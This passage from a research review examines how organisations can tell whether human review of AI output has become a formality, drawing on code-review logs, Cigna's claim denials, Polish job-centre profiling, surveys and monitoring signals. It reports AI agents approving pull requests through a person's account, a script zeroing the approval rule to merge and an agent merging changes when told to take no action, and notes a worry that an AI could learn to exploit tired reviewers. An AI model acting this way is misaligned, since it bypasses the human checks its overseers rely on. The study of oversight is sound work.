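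Manji had set up the work so that one agent session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. Manji sometimes made the decision and had the session pass it on, and sometimes left the decision to the session. Some of the 71 approvals therefore involved a human decision, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which ones, so nobody can now identify them.

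Manji found the extent of this by matching GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. The matching seems reliable, since a hand check of 30 matches found one error. But Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so anyone who looked a few months later would have found only normal-looking approvals. The other 192 merges were approved from two engineers' accounts, and because the transcripts came only from Manji's machine, Manji could not check whether agents had submitted some of those approvals too.

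Any study that treats an account as a person could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer approves 70 of every 100 changes and objects to the other 30. An agent then takes over half of the reviews through the same account and approves everything. The account's approval rate rises to 85%, although the engineer is as strict as ever with the changes they still read. The log would look the same if the engineer had become more lenient. It is not known how many other companies have agents review changes through people's accounts.

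The records could also make a merge look worse than it was. On 14 October an agent used the account of Manji, the technical lead, to merge seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. The approvals on six of them were for outdated versions. In GitHub's history, Manji appears to have rushed the merges through. But the agent was only combining the pieces on a working branch, which the approval rule did not cover, and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main codebase.

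In the week before 3 October, agents repeatedly switched off the approval rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Of the 59 merges that week, 18 lacked the required evidence. Reviewers approved 14 of those only after the merge and never approved the other 4. Someone who counted approvals without comparing timestamps would have classed the 14 as reviewed.

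Manji directed the agents at the company studied, chose which incidents to report and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No auditor has assessed the evidence. Many of the findings are unflattering to Manji, which makes deliberate whitewashing unlikely, but an outsider might have picked different incidents. Two weeks of enforcement are far too short to show whether anyone's review weakened. The case is still useful because it illustrates how a company's approval records can stop describing human review even if no reviewer has become less careful.

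### What the engineers did before approving

Manji also asked the two engineers five questions. One engineer reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff lists the changed lines). Their own review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings against real data and decides whether to approve. A human still makes the decision, but someone who mainly checks what an agent found may miss what it overlooked.

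The same engineer approved two pull requests in mid-October on condition that the developers first fix a flaw that could let a wrong figure pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The engineer had caught the problem, but anyone calculating a catch rate from the approvals would count it as a miss.

Other approvals look careless in a log but are harmless. When someone updates a pull request, GitHub cancels the existing approval and a reviewer has to approve it again. About a quarter of the company's pull requests needed this repeat approval after the team began working under this rule in late September. Often the update only brought in other people's finished work. The engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", which seems reasonable because there is nothing new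 to check. A team that updates its pull requests more often will therefore produce more quick, silent approvals, even if it reviews new code as carefully as before.

Both engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that had passed in the official run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The other said that reading only the diff added little. These answers suggest that the type of check may matter more than the time it takes. However, Manji manages both engineers, so they may have been reluctant to admit skipping reviews.

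### Denials signed in batches

It is unclear how often a person made the decision at Bashi AI. Former employees of the American health insurer Cigna describe a process designed so that doctors could sign decisions without examining them.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, the system proposes a denial for a company doctor to sign. Like the hospital alerts, PXDX uses fixed rules, not a learned model. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

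At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, so the average doesn't show that a doctor glanced at each claim. One doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds per claim. Two also said the claims arrived without basic facts about the patient, so working more slowly would not have helped much unless the doctor also opened the file.

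Review of these claims seems to have been nominal from the start, so the 1.2 seconds are not evidence that it weakened over time, and someone looking for a downward trend might have found none. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, and the savings depended on that. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay. Cigna had the data to notice how fast its doctors were working, because it sent them monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

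Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. Cigna declined to give more detail. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that after patients sued, the company called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PXDX.

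Few of the denials were reviewed again. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld it, partly because the patient had no previous record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

The court has not decided whether the process was lawful. *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to revise them. The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim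 denial lawsuit* (InsuranceNewsNet). By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026), the two sides proposed to finish their written arguments over whether the case can be a class action in March 2027.

### Clerks who rarely changed a score and judges who stopped following one

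Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile and the help they could apply for. About a third of unemployed people were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes.

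The software was supposed to advise the clerks, who could change its result and reportedly did so in 0.58% of cases. The low rate suggests that clerks approved its results without much review, and HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that many did treat the decision as the computer's. But it also reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile, so a clerk who disagreed may have had little choice.

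Other clerks adjusted the profile to what the person expected. They may not have needed to override the software to do this. One interview question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, and a clerk could influence the score by choosing a different one. The records would then show that the clerk agreed with the computer. The 0.58% therefore probably understates how much clerks influenced the results, though nobody knows by how much. As a single overall figure, it also doesn't measure whether clerks became more deferential over the years.

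The government may even have wanted clerks to make few changes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the authorities promoted profiling as a transparent and standardised way to allocate help, and clerks who often departed from the score would have made the results less uniform. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later ruled on procedural grounds that the system violated data protection standards, and a new government withdrew it.

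A 2011 law in the US state of Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which uses data from more than a million criminal cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail, but that the change faded as they returned to their previous habits.

Long use of a tool therefore doesn't always make people defer to it. The judges could carry on with what they were already doing, like the doctor who sees an alert after choosing a drug. For the Polish clerks, accepting the score took less effort than changing it. In both places people seem to have done what was easiest, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

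### Choosing to check less, and failing to notice

Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully.

Some participants deliberately checked less when a task mattered little, when time was short or when the AI had been doing well. One described examining the AI's work at first, then no longer checking it after deciding that it was good enough. A sensible reviewer might save effort this way, but complacency would look the same from outside. Another said that they knew they were checking too little and did it anyway, so the problem was discipline, not awareness.

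Others noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention. One said they might not realise it when they were very busy. Another realised it when the AI cited an article that did not exist, and began to check more. Interviews are likely to miss many such lapses, since people can describe only the ones they eventually discovered.

Reviewers who check less over time would need different help depending on the reason. A reminder might work for someone who has drifted without noticing, but someone who lacks discipline would learn nothing new from it. Someone who checks less because the stakes seem low may need better information about the consequences of an error.

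Several people also described staying busy without evaluating anything beyond whether the final result ran. They kept prompting the AI, approved its actions and told it to fix whatever didn't work. The later experiment measured how common this was. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but they fixed the defect in only 28.

Many of the extra checks could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

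An activity log would therefore have overstated how well the participants were reviewing. It would also have missed their improvement between rounds. They did an extra check on 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but fixed almost twice as large a share of the defects in the second.

### Developers who say they have become stricter

Developers report reviewing AI-written code more strictly than one would infer from the pull request logs. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked each respondent matching questions about AI-written and human-written changes.

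| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: the reviewer has reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Reimplements or partly rewrites difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

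The typical respondent rated AI-written code one step lower than human-written code on the trust scale, whatever their exposure to AI code. If long exposure made people complacent, we might expect this gap to nearly disappear among the most exposed reviewers, but the correlation between exposure and the size of the gap was only −0.13. This is some evidence against a large effect on trust, but trust is not the same as checking, and the survey questioned people only once.

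*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to report other answers from the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. Respondents said whether they would accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests. If the change was supposed to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52.3% would probably accept it from a human and 19.7% from an AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation.

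Of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer about how their habits had changed, 62.5% said they now do more active checking, such as running the code themselves. One wrote, "I stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions", and now examines them as closely as possible.

A few respondents (6%) had started to give shorter, more procedural feedback on code that looked like raw AI output. They used to write long comments to teach the author something, and saw less point in this when the author was a machine. Reviewers who stop teaching will write less even if they read just as carefully, which is another reason for caution about the falling comment counts in Yu and colleagues' study of GitHub reviewers. The survey can't show how much of the decline this explains.

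### Why reviewers' accounts and their logs disagree

The survey and the logs disagree partly because they measure different things. In the survey, people mainly reported whether they are stricter with AI than with human colleagues, while the logs show whether reviewers became more lenient over time. Suppose a reviewer always blocks 20% of human-written changes, and blocks 50% of AI-written ones at first but only 25% a year later. They can truthfully say they are stricter with AI, even though their log shows a steep decline in how often they block its changes.

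But this doesn't fully reconcile the two, because by June 2025 the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study were approving agents' changes more often than people's. The agents' code may have been better, or the survey may have reached more sceptical developers. Rahman and colleagues had nearly 3,900 email addresses to draw on and also advertised on LinkedIn, and developers annoyed by AI-written code may have been the most willing to answer.

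People may also describe how they think they should review. A developer asked how they handle an uncertain change probably recalls the rule they try to follow or a memorable difficult case, not the twentieth routine approval of the week. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that faulty memory and the wish to look responsible can affect such answers.

Self-reports can still be informative when each person is compared only with themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Participants who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others, but people tended to spend longer and run the code more often on tasks where they rated themselves as more thorough than usual. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point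 scale for the task where they succeeded. Asking reviewers whether they checked a particular decision more or less carefully than usual may reveal more than asking whether they are careful in general. However, their answers would not show a slow decline in checking if their idea of "usual" declined too.

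## Which signals show that review has become a formality

Reviewers can't reliably report a gradual decline in their own checking, so organisations look for signs of it in their logs. But ordinary logs don't record which suggestions were wrong, so nearly every signal in them is indirect. Most of these signals also change when the AI, the work or the software changes.

### Approval rates, streaks and differences between reviewers

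Before calculating an acceptance rate, an organisation has to separate suggestions that someone reviewed and accepted from those that took effect without review. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring companies' use of AI, argues that if records mix the two, no one can use them to tell well-judged trust from rubber-stamping. Some approvals may also come from agents using a person's account, as Manji found at Bashi AI.

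Even a clean acceptance rate changes for reasons unrelated to review. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the coding software, probably because the model's training data had become outdated. Someone reading a dashboard could mistake that drop for growing vigilance. Acceptance also differed between projects.

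A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that users are likely to reject. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used logs from 535 programmers to build a model that predicts which Copilot suggestions they would reject. In the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. Hiding the 53% that the model rated least likely to be accepted would have raised this rate to about 46%, without any programmer making a different decision. The researchers expect the real increase to be smaller. GitHub has since built a simple version of the filter into Copilot.

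Yu and colleagues suggest in their June 2026 study that teams flag long runs of approvals for a second inspection. But a streak mostly repeats what the approval rate already shows. If a reviewer approves 90% of changes, any given 20 in a row have a 12% chance of all being approved. At 97%, the chance is 54%. A fixed limit of 20 would therefore flag many reviewers just because their AI is good. A streak is more informative when it is much longer than the reviewer's usual rate would predict, though a batch of nearly identical changes could also produce one. Only 5 of the 400 reviewers in the study approved everything they reviewed, while 52 never approved anything.

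Comparing colleagues seems more promising, because they review the same AI in the same months, but they can differ in skill as well as care. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that skill explains 39% of the variation in how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the researchers work, the study covered more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Radiologists seem to consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence.

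An unsure reviewer of AI code might object more often to be safe, so an organisation that takes frequent objections as a sign of care could hold up its least skilled reviewer as an example. Comparing reviewers' objection rates is also unfair unless they receive similar suggestions, because a security specialist may get the most doubtful ones.

### Time in a queue and time spent reading

The time between a suggestion's arrival and the reviewer's decision is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how long the reviewer spent reading. Suppose a reviewer used to start reading a pull request 3.4 hours after it arrived and spend 30 minutes on it, but now starts after 13.4 hours and spends 6 minutes. The total has risen from 3.9 hours to 13.5, the same increase that Yu and colleagues found, although reading time has fallen by four-fifths. They also found almost no relationship between this delay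 and whether the reviewer approved.

In its own code review, Meta (2022) measures how long a change waits for reviewers ("Time In Review") separately from how long they spend looking at it ("Eyeball Time"). Meta tries to shorten the wait and watches Eyeball Time for signs of rubber-stamping. One of its tools offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish one, which raised the number of review actions per day by 17%. If total Eyeball Time had stayed the same, reviewers would have spent about 15% less time on each action. Meta doesn't report what happened to Eyeball Time.

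Reading time is most informative when it is impossibly short. Nobody can examine an insurance claim in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on average. For code, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) counts a review as rushed if it goes faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, reviewing the average AI-assisted change in Bodkin and colleagues' June 2026 data, which is 772 lines long, would take nearly four hours. That limit is too strict if many of the lines are in generated files that reviewers can sensibly skip. A quick approval may also follow an earlier, careful reading.

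A long review time proves much less than a short one, since the reviewer may have left the window open or looked straight at an error without recognising it. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) sorted 75 liver tumours by the main reason radiologists missed them, which was looking too briefly for 37 and misjudging what they saw, despite looking long enough, for the other 38. The split depends on the researchers' two-second cut-off, but it suggests that even perfect eye tracking would miss many failures of review.

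It is also hard to know how long a particular check should take. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict programmers' verification times from the code and the suggestion, and their best model explained only 13% of the variation. The logs didn't show whether a programmer was reading, thinking or looking something up.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models how much checking time should fall as an AI improves. In the main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes review adds 600 minutes. If 20% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who minimises the total expected time spends 15.8 minutes checking each one. If the AI improves until only 2% are wrong, that time falls to 4.3 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of all suggestions are errors that escape review.

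Now suppose the AI hasn't improved, but the reviewer believes it has. This reviewer also cuts the time to 4.3 minutes, but lets through wrong suggestions 8.5% of the time, ten times as often as when the AI had improved. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions only on an AI reviewer, so the exact times may not apply to people. But the example shows why an organisation can't tell from reading times, even perfectly recorded ones, whether its reviewers were right to speed up.

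### Comments, silent approvals and edits

Krutauz and colleagues tested whether code that reviewers approved silently or in a hurry contained more escaped errors. They studied two large software projects, Qt and Google Chrome, before AI agents were in use. For each folder of code, they compared measures of review with the number of defects that people reported after release. Statistical models predicted defects as well or better without the review measures. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files that later had more defects, but those files had also had more defects before.

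This result seriously weakens the case for using silent approvals and rushed reviews as warning signs. However, counts for a whole folder can't show whether a particular silent approval let a defect through. Chrome also required review of every change, so the result may not hold for a team whose review has largely collapsed.

The number of review comments depends partly on how much there is to criticise. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged pull requests from AI agents were larger, failed more automatic checks and drew slightly more comments than merged ones. A fair comparison of comment counts would use changes of similar size, type and quality.

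Edits are better evidence of review when they correct a fact, because the reviewer must have noticed the error. If there are no edits, the draft may have been perfect or unread. In the data that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the share of accepted code that a developer had recently modified didn't differ meaningfully between accepted and rejected suggestions. Editing and acceptance can therefore change separately.

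### Changes in the language of comments

If reviewers stop reading closely, their comments might become vaguer before their approvals change, which would give an early warning. Yu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, their September 2026 study of 10,104 human comments on agents' code. The study uses the same reviews as the June study, so it does not independently replicate the rise in approvals.

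They divided the comments into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, and applied four standard measures of informative writing.

| Measure | What it captures | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How far a text runs before its words become repetitive | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Shannon entropy | How varied the words in a comment are, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Names from the code, file paths and line references, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
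| Constructive specificity | Share of comments with a question, a block of code or a word such as "rename" | 73.3% | 70.7% |

None of the four measures showed a reliable decline, even among comments of 15 words or more. Half of all comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little text to measure. The average comment length also stayed at about 17.5 words. In the June study, words per review fell by 28%, so reviewers seem to have commented less often without making each comment shorter or vaguer.

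Yu and colleagues did find a change using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They converted each comment into 384 numbers, then measured the distance between the average of a reviewer's earlier comments and the average of their later ones. The mean distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the same reviewer's comments into random order. Different reviewers' comments had drifted in different directions.

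This drift doesn't show that the comments got worse. Comments that a reviewer writes close together often concern the same pull request or project, so early and late comments will differ in subject even if the reviewer is as careful as ever. Shuffling mixes the subjects and removes that difference. In this study, the mix of topics changed with experience, so a change in subject is quite a plausible explanation for the drift.

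Yu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to classify five consecutive comments as coming from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on early and late groups, was just over 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It labelled 88% of the late groups correctly, but it also labelled about 62% of the early groups as late. Even a perfect classifier would show only that comments came later, which doesn't establish that the reviewer had stopped paying attention. This evidence is far too weak a basis for judging a reviewer, although Yu and colleagues call the embedding distance a usable signal for monitoring.

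Changes in reviewers' language also gave no early warning. The researchers used a Granger test, which checks whether past changes in one series help predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Changes in approval predicted later changes in technical specificity at all four time lags they tried. Changes in specificity predicted later changes in approval at only one lag, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The order is uncertain because the researchers split each reviewer's record into 50 steps, although many reviewers had written far fewer than 50 reviews. But if approvals change first, monitoring language would only confirm what the approval rate had already shown.

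### Scrutiny within a session and across risks

Comparing the beginning and end of a session avoids some of the problems of a yearly trend, because the reviewer stays the same and the AI usually does too. But people may deal with the hardest items first, which would make their later approvals look careless. Presenting items in random order would solve this. High approval rates also make a decline hard to detect. An organisation would need about 1,100 prompts from each part of the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 4% to 2%.

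How much more closely reviewers check risky suggestions than routine ones can be more informative than how closely they check on average. A reviewer who treats dangerous and routine suggestions differently must have noticed something about them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes tracking whether review takes longer as an agent's actions become more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It is a position paper and doesn't test either measure.

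Some hospital systems already record when providers open a patient's record. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care providers could open when they chose. After opening an alert, providers immediately looked at the patient's record for 28% of alerts that only gave information, 47% of those that recommended a test and 55% of those that recommended a medicine, though the last figure comes from only 31 alerts. Opening the record takes an extra step, so it is better evidence of checking than dismissing an alert.

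However, a provider could respond to the type of alert without considering whether that alert was right. A stricter test would use risks that the display doesn't label, such as the routine-looking command in the browser game that sent data to an outside server. A reviewer who slows down for commands like that has probably read them. It is harder to interpret a reviewer who responds the same way to every risk label, because reviewers may have learned that the labels are unreliable.

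### Errors that come to light later

Errors that get past review are the harm that review should prevent, so they are more relevant than clicks or comments. But reversals, bug reports and incident counts include only the errors that someone discovers, often months later. Suppose 20 errors get past review each month, and people discover each month's errors evenly over the next ten months, so they find 20 a month in total. If reviewers become careless and 40 errors a month get through, people will find only 22 in the first month after the change, and the count will take ten months to reach 40.

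The count can also change with the type of work reviewers receive. Meta's RADAR system sends low-risk code changes through automated review instead of human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR selects safer changes in the first place, so the lower rate doesn't mean that automated review is fifty times better.

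Sending safer changes to automated review can make human reviewers appear to get worse. Suppose people review 1,000 changes, of which 20 cause incidents, and half of the changes are fifty times less likely to cause an incident than the other half. If the company sends the safer half to automated review, the incident rate among human-reviewed changes rises from 2% to 3.9%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

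Anthropic found some evidence of escaped errors in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, the flagged sessions aren't a random sample, an AI model graded the harm, and users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

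### When a signal becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether developers would accept code suggestions, then used it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for each of 164 programming problems. Showing the whole solution would have been most useful. But when the model was given at least one line of the solution, it selected a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it selected only the first token (a word or part of one). Developers are likely to accept such a fragment because it is almost certainly right, but it hardly helps them. This was a simulation, and Copilot's short suggestions may have biased the model.

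Copilot's developers came to a similar conclusion. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, they originally optimised Copilot for a high acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. They now also count how many accepted characters users keep. An early version of their later training caused the opposite problem, producing long completions with too many comments.

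Developers can also change their behaviour to meet a target. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), a news article on acceptance rates, reports that some managers set targets for AI use, sometimes for acceptance itself. In it, Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warns that developers may accept more suggestions to look efficient. An organisation that rewards signs of careful review could have the same problem. Reviewers can type a single letter in a compulsory comment box, leave a window open to meet a minimum reading time, or reject good suggestions to meet a rejection quota. A target for fewer reversals could discourage people from reporting mistakes.

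Mitchell and colleagues worry that an AI trained on human approvals could also learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers approve without much thought. Approvals would then rise partly because the AI had learned to exploit weak review. They suggest checking whether the AI's style changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue, though they have no evidence yet that this happens. They also warn that employers could use monitoring data to judge staff performance, which would give reviewers another reason to manipulate the data.

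### A reviewer who approves more and works faster

Suppose a reviewer approves 68% of an AI's suggestions in January and spends an average of 8 minutes on each. By July, the reviewer approves 76% and spends 6 minutes. The changes in approval rate and average time don't show whether the reviewer has become more skilled, the work has become easier, or the reviewer now approves a quarter of the suggestions without reading them.

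The missing measurement is whether the decisions were right. Experienced people could measure this by rejudging a random sample of the reviewer's approvals and objections without seeing what the reviewer decided, as they would for moderators' flags. The table shows what they would find if their judgements were perfect.

| | Suggestions that are wrong | Catch rate | False objection rate | Wrong suggestions among approvals | Justified objections |
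|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 60% | 20% | 18% | 56% |
| July, more skilled | 30% | 66% | 6% | 13% | 83% |
| July, easier work | 10% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| July, skips a quarter | 30% | 45% | 15% | 22% | 56% |

The share of objections that are justified distinguishes the three cases most clearly. It rises when the reviewer becomes more skilled, falls when the work gets easier, and stays level when the reviewer skips reviews at random.

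Rejudging objections alone isn't enough, however, because a combination of changes could also leave the justified share at 56%. For example, if the AI improved and the reviewer became more skilled, the two effects could cancel out. Rejudging the approvals too would reveal this, since far fewer of them would be wrong. But a small team could easily miss the rise from 18% to 22% among approvals, because detecting it would require about 1,500 rejudged approvals from each period.

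The spread of reading times would also help distinguish skipped suggestions from faster reading. If the reviewer skipped a quarter of the suggestions, those times would cluster near zero while the rest stayed at about 8 minutes. If the reviewer became more skilled or the work became easier, most times would become somewhat shorter. A reviewer could hide the cluster by leaving unread suggestions open, so reading times can only supplement the rejudged decisions.

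Errors may also become easier to spot, which would raise the catch rate even if the reviewer became no more skilled. To rule this out, the organisation would have to test the reviewer in both months on equally difficult errors, for instance by planting them.

The table below ranks the signals from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement that assumes nobody is manipulating the signal.

| Signal | What it can prove alone | What it can prove in combination |
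|---|---|---|
| Blind rejudging of approvals and objections | How well the reviewer separated good suggestions from wrong ones | With errors of equal difficulty, whether the reviewer's skill or attention changed |
| Escaped errors and reversals | That particular errors got past review | With stable work and a search for undiscovered errors, whether more are getting through |
| Decision time too short for reading | That the reviewer didn't read the item just before deciding | With a record of earlier viewing, that the reviewer skipped it |
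| Edits that correct facts | That the reviewer caught those errors | With an audit of the original drafts, what share the reviewer caught |
| Greater scrutiny of unlabelled risks | That the reviewer probably noticed something in the content | With rejudged decisions, whether effort goes where the errors are |
| Decline within a session | That decisions change during a session | With random order and known errors, that the catch rate falls |
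| Acceptance or override rate | An upper limit on how many errors the reviewer stops, if objections are very rare | With the AI's error rate and the share of objections that are justified, the catch rate |
| Comments per change or line | That the amount of written feedback changed | With similar work and known errors, whether reviewers point out fewer problems |
| Spread between reviewers | That decisions differ, if reviewers receive similar items | With rejudged decisions, whether skill or willingness to object explains it |
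| Silent approvals | Only that the reviewer left no comment | With viewing records, how many the reviewer never opened |
| Approval streaks | Little beyond the approval rate | With the reviewer's usual rate, which periods deserve an audit |
| Drift in the language of comments | That the wording or subject changed | No proven use for detecting inattention |
| Time from arrival to decision | That the item waited | With actual reading time, whether a backlog is growing while reading gets shorter |

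## How an organisation can monitor its own reviewers

Ordinary logs don't show how many errors reviewers catch, so an organisation has to measure this deliberately. It is easiest to start at launch, before anyone has got used to the system.

### Records and a baseline

For each suggestion, the organisation should save exactly what the reviewer saw, which version of the AI produced it, who reviewed it and what they decided. It should also record reading time, leaving out periods when the reviewer was idle or had another window open, so that it can spot approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the suggestion.

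The record must also show who or what submitted the decision. Manji found that agents had approved changes through a person's account, and recommends giving agents their own accounts and reserving approval for people. On GitHub, any account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so separate accounts aren't enough. A team can solve this by naming only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Telling agents not to approve changes is a much weaker safeguard. At Manji's company, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

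Some actions never reach a reviewer, and the organisation needs to know which. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a list of what their AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including no approval. If the list is up to date, an analyst can tell whether a change in the approval rate comes from the reviewers or from a new rule that lets the AI act without review.

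In the first few weeks, the organisation should measure the AI's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate and false objection rate. It should also have reviewers do some of the work without the AI, since it can't detect lost skill later without knowing how skilled they were at the start. It should set aside half of the test errors so that it can test reviewers a year later on new errors of the same difficulty. An organisation that has used its system for years can't recover this baseline. The best substitute is to compare its experienced reviewers with newcomers, although the two groups may differ in more than their exposure to the AI.

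### A second opinion, blind to the first

Every month, experienced people should rejudge a random sample of suggestions without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Reviewers usually approve far more than they reject, so it is best to sample approvals and rejections separately and then scale each sample's results up to the total for its group.

Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 suggestions and object to the other 100. The second reviewers judge 200 of the approvals and all 100 objections. They find that 10 of the 200 approvals were wrong, which implies about 45 wrong approvals among all 900. They also find that 40 of the objections were justified. The first reviewers therefore caught 40 of about 85 wrong suggestions, a catch rate of 47%. They also objected to 60 of about 915 good suggestions, a false objection rate of 6.6%.

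The 47% catch rate is much less precise than it looks. If 10 of 200 sampled approvals were wrong, the true share could plausibly be from 2.4% to 9%, which puts the catch rate between about 33% and 65%. The estimate becomes less precise as the AI improves, because the sample will contain fewer errors.

Second reviewers miss errors too. If they recognise only 80% of the wrong approvals, there are actually about 56 of them and the catch rate is 42%. Having two people independently judge some of the same items would give a rough idea of how many errors they miss. For some items, second reviewers should also form their own answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI doesn't mislead them the way it misled the first reviewer.

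Blind review is the only one of these methods that measures how reviewers handle the AI's real errors, but finding each one takes skilled staff a lot of time. Planted errors take less time because the organisation already knows the answer and can choose how many to use.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long planted errors in live work. Their method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025) that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the officer must examine the bag again without the fake item, in case it also contains a real threat.

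Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the officers' scores with their results on covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more fake threats also caught more real ones. An officer whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

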